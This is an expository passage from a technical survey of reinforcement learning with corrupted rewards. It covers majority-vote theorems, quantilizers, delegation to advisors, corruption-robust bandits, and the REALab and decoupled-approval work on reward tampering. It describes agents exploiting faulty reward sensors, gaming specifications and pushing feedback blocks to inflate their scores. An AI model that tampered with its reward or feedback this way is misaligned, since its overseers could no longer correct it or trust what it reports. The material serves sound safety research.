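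The four-room example from the previous section shows why exactly 2*q* observers are too few. At most two of the rooms could be corrupt. Suppose each room now has a screen that rates all four, and all the screens agree about B and C. The screens in A and D show 1/4 for A and 1 for D, while the screens in B and C show the reverse. Either pair could be corrupt, so D could be worth either 1 or 1/4. A fifth room with a screen would break the tie, as would a single safe room whose screen covered the other four.

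A tie like this requires the false reports to agree. If A and D gave different wrong values for D, three observers would contradict each one, and only the true value would remain possible. Unrelated faults in two sensors will rarely produce the same wrong number, but faults with a common cause easily could.

### The majority theorem

Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 19 turns the rule into a guarantee. It assumes limited corruption and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. For every state s′, at least one of these conditions must hold:

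- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from some safe state;
- the agent can observe it from more than 2*q* states.

Then some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps. In the proof, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the diameter, which is the expected time to travel by the best route between the two states that are furthest apart.

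1. If the agent observes s′ from a safe state, the report is accurate by assumption.
2. If it observes s′ from *m* > 2*q* states, at most *q* of the reports are false. The other *m* − *q* reports are true, so they all show the same value, and *m* − *q* is greater than *q*. The true value wins a majority vote.
3. The agent therefore only has to stand in every state *s* and see its report on every s′, which makes S² pairs.
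4. Let it choose actions at random. From anywhere, some policy reaches a given state *s* in at most D expected steps, so by Markov's inequality that policy arrives within 2D steps at least half the time. The random agent makes the same 2D choices as that policy with probability 1/A^(2D). In each block of 2D steps it therefore reaches *s* with probability at least 1/(2 × A^(2D)), and the expected time to reach *s* is at most 2D × 2A^(2D) = 4D × A^(2D).
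5. Each visit to *s* shows the report on a particular s′ with probability 1/S, so seeing one pair takes at most 4D × A^(2D) × S expected steps.
6. Adding up all S² pairs gives a total of at most 4D × A^(2D) × S³.

Everitt and colleagues run their experiments with ordinary feedback in a five-by-five grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and needs eight moves to get from one corner to the opposite one. With S = 25, A = 5 and D = 8, the bound is 32 × 5^16 × 25³, or about 7.6 × 10^16 steps. An agent taking a million steps a second would need about 2,400 years to take that many.

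The bound is this large mostly because of the proof, not the problem. Step 4 allows nearly five trillion steps for reaching one cell because it counts only walks that follow the best route exactly. If a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, a random walk gets from one corner of this grid to the opposite one in about 134 steps on average. An agent with a map could do much better still by touring the grid and waiting in each cell until it had seen all 25 reports, which takes about 95 steps per cell, or 2,400 steps altogether. The theorem establishes that learning is possible, but its bound doesn't help estimate how long learning takes.

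Everitt and colleagues mention that a similar theorem holds under slightly weaker conditions if the agent identifies corrupt states and ignores their reports. In the robot's house, the kitchen and hall screens agree with each other and contradict the cupboard's, so the robot can tell that the cupboard is corrupt. Since at most one room is corrupt, every other screen must be accurate. If the house also has a pantry whose reward is shown only on the hall's screen, the robot can learn that reward from this one report, although the original theorem requires three.

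### What the CR agent gains

The CR agent is the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward. Under the conditions of Theorem 19, its regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps *t* grows (Theorem 20). In the four-room example, where each sensor covered only its own room, its regret could stay at 3/4 per step forever.

The proof compares it with a cruder policy that explores at random until it has learned the true reward function, then switches to UCRL2, a published algorithm for ordinary MDPs whose regret grows roughly as the square root of *t*. Exploration takes at most a fixed number of steps, independent of *t*. UCRL2 can fail, but Everitt and colleagues set its chance of failure to 1/√t, and a failure adds at most *t* to the regret, so failures add at most √t on average. The crude policy's regret per step therefore goes to zero in every environment in the class.

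By definition, no policy has lower average regret under the CR agent's prior than the CR agent itself. Suppose the agent's regret in some environment μ grew in proportion to *t*. The prior gives μ a positive weight b(μ), so the agent's average regret would be at least b(μ) times its regret in μ. This would eventually exceed the crude policy's average regret, which contradicts the definition.

The same argument gives a rate, since the CR agent's regret in μ is at most the crude policy's bound divided by b(μ). If the prior gives the true environment a weight of one in a million, the guarantee is a million times weaker. This dependence on b(μ) leaves a small gap in the published proof. The theorem covers infinite classes of environments and claims that worst-case regret vanishes. But the weights in an infinite class get arbitrarily close to zero, so the argument as written only shows that regret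 vanishes in each environment separately. For a finite class the two claims are equivalent.

Decoupled feedback helps an agent recognise false rewards, but it doesn't change the agent's objective. If the robot maximised the numbers on whatever screen it was looking at, it would stand in the cupboard, because the faulty screen there shows an average of 0.33 and the kitchen and hall screens show an average of 0.2. Theorem 20 requires both the extra reports and an agent that treats them as evidence.

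### Four kinds of feedback

Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare four ways of teaching an agent what people want.

| Feedback | States from which the agent learns the reward of s′ | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only s′ | Only if s′ is safe or nothing is corrupt |
| A supervisor's actions | States from which s′ is a few steps away | Often not |
| Stories | Any state where the agent can hear stories | Yes, if there are more than 2*q* of these |
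| Occasional careful evaluation | Safe states, such as the laboratory | Yes, if the evaluator can judge s′ from there |

For the second kind, they use cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. A human who knows the true reward and an agent that doesn't act in the same environment, and the agent infers the reward from what the human does. If the human turns left when they could have turned right, the agent learns that the states to the left are worth at least as much as those to the right. An action mostly gives information about nearby states, so the agent can learn about each state's reward from only a few states.

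Safety researchers had disagreed about whether this kind of agent would wirehead. Some said it wouldn't, because it uses its senses only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them. Others said it is as easy to fool as any reinforcement learner, because it sees only a consequence of the true reward, the human's behaviour. Both could be right, since the first group was talking about the agent's incentive and the second about its ability to recognise corruption. The theorem concerns only the ability to recognise corruption.

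Everitt and colleagues construct a case where such an agent fails. A robot can drive itself and a human to either of two rooms, or it can wait and let the human press a button marked 1 or 2. The buttons work only in room 2, and they are unreliable. Whenever the robot waits in room 2, it sees the human press button 2, and half the time they end up in room 1. Two hypotheses explain this equally well.

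| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Room the human prefers | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| Button the human really presses | 1 | 2 |
| Button the robot sees the human press | 2 | 2 |
| Is the robot's view in room 2 corrupt? | Yes | No |
| Chance that the press leads to room 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the robot thinks corruption is less likely than an accurate view, it adopts hypothesis 2 and stays in room 2 permanently. If hypothesis 1 is true, the robot then has maximum regret. The human's buttons do nothing in room 1, so the robot learns nothing by watching the human there. All the evidence about either room comes from room 2, which is the one that might be corrupt. The condition fails with one observer and *q* = 1.

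The example relies on a coincidence. In Everitt and colleagues' setup, button 1 leads to room 1 with probability 1 − *p* and button 2 does so with probability 1/2 − *p*, where *p* is unknown but lies between 0 and 1/2. If the pair moved to room 1 more than half the time, the human must be pressing button 1, whatever the robot saw. Only a rate of exactly one half is ambiguous. But a robot that knew less about how the buttons worked could face the same ambiguity whatever the rate, since a reliable button 2 and a faulty button 1 might behave alike. Everitt and colleagues concede that fooling this agent requires a far more elaborate construction than fooling a reinforcement learner, so the agent may be less vulnerable.

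Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed that agents learn values from stories. News reports, novels and fairy tales describe what people do and how it turns out, and a story heard in one state can be about any other. If the agent finds a state where its story channel carries only stories that praise it, the stories it hears elsewhere can outweigh them. In the last method, a form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally gives a careful judgement of some situation, which need not be the one the agent is in. For example, a robot that suspects its reward for showering is corrupt can ask somebody in the kitchen what showering is worth. If the agent receives these judgements in a laboratory that its designers have secured, that one safe state can provide reliable feedback about every state, however many others are corrupt.

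Everitt and colleagues conclude that rewards and supervisors' actions are unlikely to solve the problem completely, but that stories and careful evaluation can under reasonably realistic assumptions. They recommend combining sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

### When the error follows the thing judged

The favourable conclusion about stories and evaluation depends on where errors come from. The assumption concerns the number of corrupt *states*, meaning places where the agent receives false reports. Everitt and colleagues defend it for faults in the agent's senses, which depend on where the agent is and not on which state a report describes. An example is a broken screen in the cupboard.

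Suppose instead that all the screens work, but the owner has a mistaken belief that the cupboard is the best room in the house.

| Where the robot is | Rating shown for the kitchen | Rating shown for the hall | Rating shown for the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Cupboard | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The owner has made one mistake, but all three rooms are corrupt under the definition because each room's report is false. A robot that assumes *q* = 1 will conclude from the matching reports that the cupboard is worth 1. Adding screens makes matters worse if the robot becomes more confident as their number grows. The laboratory doesn't help either, because a secure room protects the owner's words on their way to the robot but doesn't correct the owner's opinion.

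Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that an irrational human or a mistaken evaluation probably needs different assumptions, but that methods for ordinary corrupt-reward MDPs still apply because they don't depend on the source of the error. They are more doubtful about stories than about evaluation because an agent that hears one biased novel in a thousand rooms gets a thousand reports from a single source. Those reports could all be false, and the proof requires that fewer than half are.

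The counting argument works for any kind of voter. If the robot consults *m* people about each room, and at most *q* of them are ever mistaken, a majority is right whenever *m* > 2*q*. The designer then has to limit the number of mistaken people instead of the number of corrupt places. That limit is reasonable for errors peculiar to individuals, but nearly everyone makes many of the same errors, such as being fooled by a convincing photograph.

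The formal model omits a further difficulty with careful evaluation because it lets the agent identify s′ exactly. A person in the laboratory can't see the shower, so they judge a recording or a description of it, and the robot probably made that recording there with the sensors that fail in the shower. The evaluation is then only as good as the sensors in the state being judged, so its error again depends on s′. This problem arises even if the agent always knows where it is.

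### Limits on the amount of bad data

Much of the later theory limits corruption without using extra observers. *Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2025) studies learning in repeated episodes while an adversary corrupts both the rewards and the transitions. A thesis by Lunghi (2024) describes results of this type in which regret over T steps is of order √T + C, where C measures the total corruption. If C stays small, the agent learns almost as well as it would from clean data. But a cupboard whose meter is always wrong makes C grow in proportion to T, and the bound then no longer implies that the agent learns anything.

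*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* limits the fraction of corrupt data points. This may suit a fixed dataset, but the fraction depends on where an agent goes when it gathers its own data. A robot that spends most of its time in the cupboard collects mostly cupboard readings. A limit on the number of corrupt states holds wherever the robot goes.

The smoothness condition of Mancuso and colleagues is closer to decoupled feedback. Each sensor still measures only its own cell, but the designer assumes a limit on how quickly true reward can change between cells, so readings from neighbouring cells can be used to check that cell's reading. This assumption replaces the extra arrows in the observation graph.

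### Asking an advisor where not to go

The policy in Theorem 19 visits every state, including the corrupt ones, and collects the reward reports from each. This is harmless when the corruption is just a faulty screen. It is a poor plan if a state is corrupt because the robot has deceived or drugged its owner there, and it is impossible if the robot can't come back from a state it visits. Vanessa Kosoy's work on delegation addresses that case.

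In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 essay, an agent that knows neither its environment nor the reward can hand any decision to an advisor who knows both. A comment below the essay gives an example with three actions. One is a trap that yields 0 forever, one yields 0 for the current step, and one yields 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it delegates for a while and from then on takes the action the advisor took most often. If the agent plans over *t* steps, it delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, which is about ten thousand for a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

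The environment may also contain corrupt states, in which the advisor's choices stop being relevant. Kosoy's examples are a sabotaged channel, a manipulated operator, and someone else taking the operator's place. Kosoy proves that a Bayesian agent still obtains nearly all the achievable value when it plans far enough ahead. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the advisor avoids corruption as if the agent would do the worst possible thing once it happened.

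A follow-up, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, weakens this for finite MDPs in which the agent can see the reward. The advisor now only has to avoid catastrophic actions, have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one, and never step from a sound state into a corrupt one. In corrupt states, the reward and the advice are unreliable. Kosoy's proof replaces each hypothesis's corrupt states with a dead end where the reward is always 0, so the agent treats corruption as another trap. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* extends the idea to partial corruption, which makes the advisor's choices less reliable but not arbitrary.

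*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) is the best-developed version and gives explicit bounds for environments with traps. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It repeatedly picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon's fourth root. In this paper, every hypothesis has the same reward function and no state is corrupt, so the results on false rewards are only in the essays.

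Kosoy's condition requires the advisor to know which actions lead to corruption, but it allows any number of corrupt states and needs no second observer. The agent never has to work out a corrupt state's true reward because it avoids all such states. If the advisor is an owner who doesn't know about the dial, they could lead the robot into the cupboard while looking for a broom, and the robot would then treat the cupboard as safe.

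In the essay on merely sane advisors, Kosoy calls the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". The requirement also excludes the use she cares about most, an AI that prevents catastrophes, because the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe without help.

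## Learning from a single corrupted channel

Decoupled feedback requires a second report on each state, and Kosoy's agents require an advisor. A robot may have neither of these, only one meter in each room that gives the same reading at every visit. The two Bayesian agents fail here because each settles in a single room, and that room is the worst one in some possible house. An agent that chooses its room less predictably can limit this loss.

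### Picking at random from the good options

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If c(a) is the harm that the utility function overlooks in action *a*, and c(a) is never negative, then

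Σ P(quantilizer takes a) × c(a) ≤ 10 × Σ P(base distribution takes a) × c(a)

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is probably safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

Everitt and colleagues adapt the idea to corrupt rewards by treating all states as equally likely at the start. Their quantilising agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there permanently.

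Their Theorem 23 bounds how much this agent can lose under the limited-corruption and easy-environment assumptions used for the Bayesian agents. Let |S| be the number of states, none of which is guaranteed safe, and let *q* be the maximum number of corrupt states.

1. Every state on the list shows at least δ, so every sound state on it is worth at least δ.
2. At most *q* states on the list are corrupt, and at worst they are worth 0. If the list has L states, the agent's expected true reward per step is at least δ × (1 − q/L).
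3. By the easy-environment assumption, at most a fraction δ of the states are worth less than δ, so L is at least (1 − δ)|S|.
4. The expected true reward is therefore at least δ − [δ/(1 − δ)] × q/|S|. This is highest when 1 − δ = √(q/|S|), which gives (1 − √(q/|S|))².
5. Nobody can earn more than 1 per step, so the regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

The third step has a small gap, though the bound still holds. The assumption concerns true rewards, but the agent makes its list from readings, so a good state that is corrupt might read low and be left off. Let *m* be (1 − δ)|S|, so that at least *m* states are good, meaning their true reward is δ or more. If they all read correctly, they are all on the list with at most *q* bad states, and the chance of drawing a good state is at least m/(m + q), which is better than the 1 − q/m in the proof. Each good state that reads falsely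 low uses up one of the *q* errors, so fewer bad states can be on the list.

| Share of states that can be corrupt | Best threshold | Regret per step, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In a house of 2,000 rooms with two corrupt meters, the RL agent and the CR agent can each lose 0.9995 in reward per step, while the quantilising agent loses at most 0.06.

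The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption spreads. Under the easy-environment assumption, the average true reward across rooms is at least 1/2, so a robot that picked rooms at random would lose at most 1/2 per step on average. The theorem improves on that only when fewer than about 8.6 per cent of the states can be corrupt. In the four-room house, where half the states can be corrupt, the recommended threshold is 0.29, which excludes only room A. The robot can then lose 0.5 per step in the worst case, compared with 0.75 for the Bayesian agents and 0.375 for visiting all four rooms in turn.

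### Why this randomness helps and other kinds don't

Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing at random would not help the robot if faults landed on rooms by chance. It helps when the faults lie where the agent wants to go, as with the boat's lagoon and the shower. They compare this with Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on average but slow on certain orderings. Shuffling the list first protects it from anyone who supplies such an ordering on purpose. Similarly, one well-placed fault ruins an agent that always goes to the highest reading, but an agent that picks at random from a list of a hundred rooms has only a one in a hundred chance of choosing the faulty one.

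Many reinforcement learners already act at random some of the time. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best, but on a small share of steps it picks one uniformly at random. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, and more to those that look better. This randomness does little to protect either agent from corrupted reward. In the example of the robot with one button for the kitchen and nine for the cupboard, suppose the kitchen correctly shows 0.9. Both agents favour the nine buttons, and nine in ten of their random presses also lead to the cupboard. With enough cupboard buttons, their regret approaches 0.9 per step. The quantilising agent randomises over rooms instead of buttons, so with a threshold of 1/2 it has an even chance of choosing each room and an expected regret of 0.45.

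Its protection therefore depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the designer counts each of a hundred spots in the cupboard as a separate state but the whole kitchen as one state, the cupboard takes up a hundred places on the list and the kitchen only one.

The boat's circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues speculate that an agent that gave up that much score could choose among many ways of winning the race. They also speculate that hijacking the reward channel may take a rare and deliberate sequence of actions, which a random choice would probably miss. Nobody has counted either kind of strategy, and the second guess seems less certain, since an agent with many ways to reach its sensor would have many such sequences.

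### Agents that cannot stay in one place

Most useful tasks require more than staying in one good state, so Everitt and colleagues define a general quantilising agent that chooses among policies. Drawing at random from all policies with high observed reward could still make a corrupt choice likely, because hundreds of policies might collect their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes.

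Their solution tracks where each policy gets its reward. A state's contribution to a policy is the long-run share of time that the policy spends there, multiplied by the state's reading. A robot that goes round four rooms forever, two of which read 1 and two 0, gets 1/4 from each of the first two. A set of *k* states supports a policy at level δ if each state in it contributes at least δ/k, so those two rooms support this policy at level 1/2. The agent looks for sets that don't overlap and that cover as many states as possible. It then draws one state from all the sets together and follows the policy that this state's set supports. If the sets contain L states altogether, Theorem 28 bounds the regret per step by

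1 − δ × (1 − q/L)

The formula matches the second step of the earlier proof, but without the easy-environment assumption, δ and L can be small. The level δ can't exceed the policy's average observed reward. A robot that spends nine unrewarded steps fetching dishes for every step with reward 1 averages 0.1, so its regret bound is at least 0.9. Everitt and colleagues call the bound weak but a significant improvement on the near-total regret of the Bayesian agents. This is generous, because if no policy in that house can average more than 0.1 per step, no policy can have regret above 0.1 per step, and a bound of 0.9 adds no information.

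The general agent is also impractical, as they say, because it must first estimate the value of every stationary policy. A grid of 25 cells with five actions has about 3 × 10^17 deterministic stationary policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum essay, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a related kind of quantilisation. But the essay generalises Taylor's bound on hidden costs and doesn't count corrupt states, so its algorithm doesn't make Theorem 28 usable.

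### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantilising agent against a Q-learning agent in the five-by-five grid. One tile is corrupt and shows a reward of 1 when its true reward is 0. One, two or four goal tiles give a reward of 0.9, the other tiles give 0.1, and walking into a wall gives 0. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. The Q-learning agent acted at random on a tenth of its steps. The quantilising agent used thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0.8 is the value the theorem gives for one corrupt tile in 25.

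No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds produce the same list, the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. By definition, the agent should average 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 with one goal, 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 with two and 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72 with four. The table gives the average true rewards.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
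| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| What the definition predicts | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

Q-learning stayed on the corrupt tile and observed a reward of about 0.92 per step. The quantilising agent observed about as much and earned far more true reward, though the amount varied widely between runs because each run depends on a single draw.

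The results are close to the prediction with two and four goals, but not with one. The run-to-run spread would explain an average a few hundredths away from 0.45, but not 0.133 or 0.049, and the threshold should have made no difference. The observed rewards also don't fit the prediction, because an agent that stays on one of the two listed tiles observes at least 0.9 per step, but the average with a threshold of 0.2 was 0.838. Some runs must therefore have spent a good deal of time elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varies with the number of goals, but they don't explain the shortfall.

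Theorem 23 also doesn't apply to the grid, because its easy-environment assumption requires at least half the tiles to be worth 1/2 or more, and most are worth 0.1. For one corrupt state in 25, the theorem would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64, but the true reward calculated from the definition itself is lower with one or two goals.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested Taylor's original quantilizer on three harder tasks, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In a driving task, the car is meant to reach a finish line, but the reward it observes is for moving right. A simulated hopping robot is meant to travel forward but is rewarded for leaning forward. In a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learners exploited the flawed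 reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than they did.

Plain imitation of the recorded play was harder to beat. A quantilizer did substantially better than imitation only in the hopping task, when it copied the top 1 per cent of attempts. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Carey's theory had favoured quantilizing in pinball. He proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the visible reward may overstate performance by any amount but can understate it only up to a limit, and only pinball meets that condition. If the errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation keeps a guarantee.

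### Corruption that stands out

Quantilising limits the damage without identifying the false readings. Mancuso and colleagues identify them when the corruption is "spiky", meaning that false readings break an assumed limit on how fast true reward can change between states. Two states clash if their readings differ by more than the distance between them. Each state gets a violation score, either the number of states it clashes with or the total size of those clashes. (The printed formula for the second score takes a minimum where the description requires a maximum.) They assume that every corrupt state's score, counting only its clashes with sound states, is higher than any sound state's score, counting all its clashes.

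The detection algorithm is short:

1. Sort all states by violation score, highest first.
2. Take the next state. If it still clashes with any state not yet marked, mark it as corrupt and repeat this step.
3. If it doesn't, stop. The marked states are the corrupt ones.

The assumption about scores puts every corrupt state ahead of every sound one in the list. Two sound states never clash, so the algorithm stops exactly when it has marked the last corrupt state. In the grid with the two false corner cells, each corner clashes with eight other cells, and no sound cell clashes with more than two. The algorithm marks both corners, then stops because the next cell no longer clashes with anything.

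Once the agent knows which readings are false, the sound ones limit what the corrupt states can be worth. The lower bound for a corrupt state *x* is the highest value of R(y) − d(x, y) over the sound states *y*, and the upper bound is the lowest value of R(y) + d(x, y), where d(x, y) is the distance between the two states. For each corner of the grid, these bounds are 6 and 7. Mancuso and colleagues prove that an agent that plans with the upper bounds has a regret of at most the sum of the gaps between the two bounds over the states it visits. They acknowledge that this limit on regret can be as large as the difference between the best and worst possible totals, but suggest that it could help an agent choose which state to ask a supervisor about.

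The second result shows that the agent has zero regret if some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state. The agent trains on the lower bounds, which equal the true reward in uncorrupted states and never exceed it in corrupt ones. That optimal policy therefore receives its true return in training, and no other policy can receive more.

They tested this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The published scores are consistent with episodes of eight moves. An agent that learned from the corrupted rewards went straight to a corner and stayed there, for an observed total of 73 and a true total of 48. The agent with the detection algorithm reached 64, the same as an agent that saw the true rewards, but needed 57,000 episodes compared with about 31,000. In a second grid, two more corrupt cells lie across the best route, which violates the condition for zero regret. The agent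 with the detection algorithm still reached 64, but needed about twice as many episodes as the agent that saw the true rewards. Their diagram gives those two cells a true reward of 6, but a total of 64 is possible only if they are worth 8, as their rule for the other cells also implies.

The assumption about scores is demanding, and the kitchen robot's house doesn't satisfy it. Suppose the designer allows a difference of up to 0.6 between adjoining rooms. The readings are 0.6 in the kitchen, 0 in the hall and 1 in the cupboard, so only the hall and the cupboard differ by too much. The robot can't tell whether the cupboard's reading is too high or the hall's is too low. Even in a large house, false readings that rose gradually over many rooms would never exceed the allowed difference.

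### A budget for corruption

A larger body of work leaves the number of corrupt states open and limits the total corruption over time. Much of it concerns bandits, problems in which a learner chooses among options round after round and has no states to move between. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), an adversary adds an error c_t of at most 1 to the reward in round *t*, subject to

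|c_1| + |c_2| + … + |c_T| ≤ C

where T is the number of rounds and C is the budget. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) instead limits the number of rounds that the adversary may corrupt. The learner's aim in the first paper is low regret in the clean rewards, which corresponds to true reward here.

According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the first regret bounds, from 2018, multiplied the corruption budget C by a term that grows with the number of rounds T. In 2019, other researchers showed that the best possible bound adds the two, and a regret of o(T) + O(C) became the standard benchmark, where o(T) is any term that grows more slowly than T. For example, over a million rounds with a budget of 1,000, and ignoring constants, √T × C is a million, which is no guarantee at all, while √T + C is 2,000.

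Reinforcement learning followed the same course. Lykouris and colleagues gave the first algorithms for repeated episodes, and Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, made the corruption term additive. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then obtained a regret of about

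min(1/Δ, √T) + C

for problems with finitely many states, where T is the number of episodes and Δ is the difference in reward between the best policy and the second best. Their algorithm doesn't need to know C, and they call this the first bound of its kind that is optimal in the worst case. For very large problems in which rewards and transitions have a linear structure, they reach √T + C only with an algorithm too slow to run. Their efficient one gives √((1 + C)T).

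Every algorithm loses on the order of C in the worst case, by an argument close to the mirror argument. Suppose the kitchen gives reward 1 and the pantry 0 in one house, and the reverse holds in another. In the second house, an adversary with budget C can show the first house's readings for C steps. The robot can't tell the houses apart during those steps, and its losses in the two houses add up to C, so it loses at least C/2 in one of them.

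*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret bound of roughly U + √(UC), where U depends on the size of the problem, the gap between actions and the logarithm of T. When the corruption budget C is large, this is much less than C/2, so it can't bound regret in true reward. It can only bound regret in the rewards the learner receives, including false ones, and a learner that collects false rewards can do very well by that measure.

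Not knowing the corruption budget C also limits what a learner can guarantee. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who learns what buyers will pay, and shows that without knowledge of C no algorithm can guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T. In the proof, the seller can learn that buyers would pay more only by posting high prices, and loses 1/2 each time buyers won't pay them. A seller with low regret in the uncorrupted case must therefore post few high prices, so an adversary can falsify the results with a small budget.

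All these algorithms rely on the total error being limited. When it is, a learner that keeps returning to an option eventually collects more correct readings than false ones, and the false ones affect its average less and less. The cupboard's meter is wrong by 1 on every visit, so a budget of 1,000 is used up after 1,000 visits, and the next visit violates the theorem's assumption. A budget that covered every visit would have to grow with T, and the bound would then guarantee nothing.

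*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret* distinguishes strong corruption, where the adversary sees the learner's choice before picking the error, from weak corruption, where it must commit to an error for every option beforehand. The stuck meter in the cupboard is only weak corruption, because its behavior is fixed before the first step, but its total corruption eventually exceeds any fixed budget.

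## Tampering and decoupling in trained systems

AIXI, the value learners and the Bayesian agents for corrupted rewards are mathematical definitions, and most experiments on them use small grids in which the designer writes the corruption function by hand. A neural network instead gets its training feedback from sensors, test programs or people, which it may be able to disturb in ways that nobody listed beforehand. The training method also doesn't guarantee that the network will aim at reward.

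### Feedback made of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents simulated 3D tasks in which an agent can disturb its own feedback. The agent moves an avatar around a room to collect apples. Most simulators pass the reward straight to the agent, so no action can alter it on the way. REALab instead communicates with the agent through "registers", objects in the room that store a number.

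The main kind of register is a pair of blocks, with the number given by the distance between them. To send a reward of 0.6, the program places the second block 0.6 units from where the first block originally stood. If the agent has pushed the first block 5 units back, the distance is 5.6, and every later reading will also be 5 too high. Pushing the second block corrupts only the current reading, because the program moves that block again at the next step.

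The formal model behind REALab, the corrupt feedback MDP, extends the corrupt-reward MDP. With each action, the agent can send a query *k*, such as a question about some other action. The supervisor's true answer in state *s* is δ(s, k), and the agent observes c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where s′ is the next state and c is the corruption function. Kumar and colleagues assume that the supervisor's answer is correct before corruption, so their model excludes errors like the badly chosen score in the boat race.

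The assumptions of the corrupt-reward MDP fit REALab only loosely. REALab's corruption follows from the simulated physics, and it is a fixed function if the state includes the position of every block. But the agent sees only what is in front of its avatar, so it often doesn't know the state. The blocks also have far more wrong positions than right ones, so no small limit on the number of corrupt states would hold.

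Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete" test. An agent design that tampers there should worry anyone who plans to use it elsewhere, but a design that passes may still tamper in the real world, which offers many more ways to do so. The amount of tampering also depends on where the experimenters place the blocks. The agents can do the tasks without noticing the blocks, and when the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents never explored enough to learn that they could tamper, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance.

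### Judging an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a new training method. The method builds on approval feedback, in which a supervisor scores an action by how good its long-term consequences are likely to be. The agent is myopic: it maximises only the score of its next action. It therefore has no reason to go somewhere in order to tamper later, but it still has a reason to tamper if a single action can raise the next score.

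One remedy would be for the agent to describe each action to the supervisor and wait for the score before acting. The action couldn't then affect its own score, but the supervisor would have to keep up with the agent. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions, *a* and *k*, independently from its policy. It takes *a* and asks the supervisor about *k*. It then learns only from the score for *k*:

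θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, α is a small step size, d is the score the agent observes, and π(k | s) is the policy's probability of choosing *k* in state *s*. The last factor is the direction to change θ that makes *k* more likely, so a high score makes the agent choose *k* more often. Ordinary learning from approval uses the same formula with k = a.

Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the supervisor is judging. The observed score is then d = δ(s, k) + c(s′), where the added amount c(s′) depends only on the state that follows the action taken.

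1. It splits into two parts, the average of δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s) and the average of c(s′) × ∇ log π(k | s). The δ part is exactly the update that honest scores would give.
2. The next state s′ depends on *a*, and the agent drew *a* independently of *k*. The corruption part is therefore the average of c(s′) multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s).
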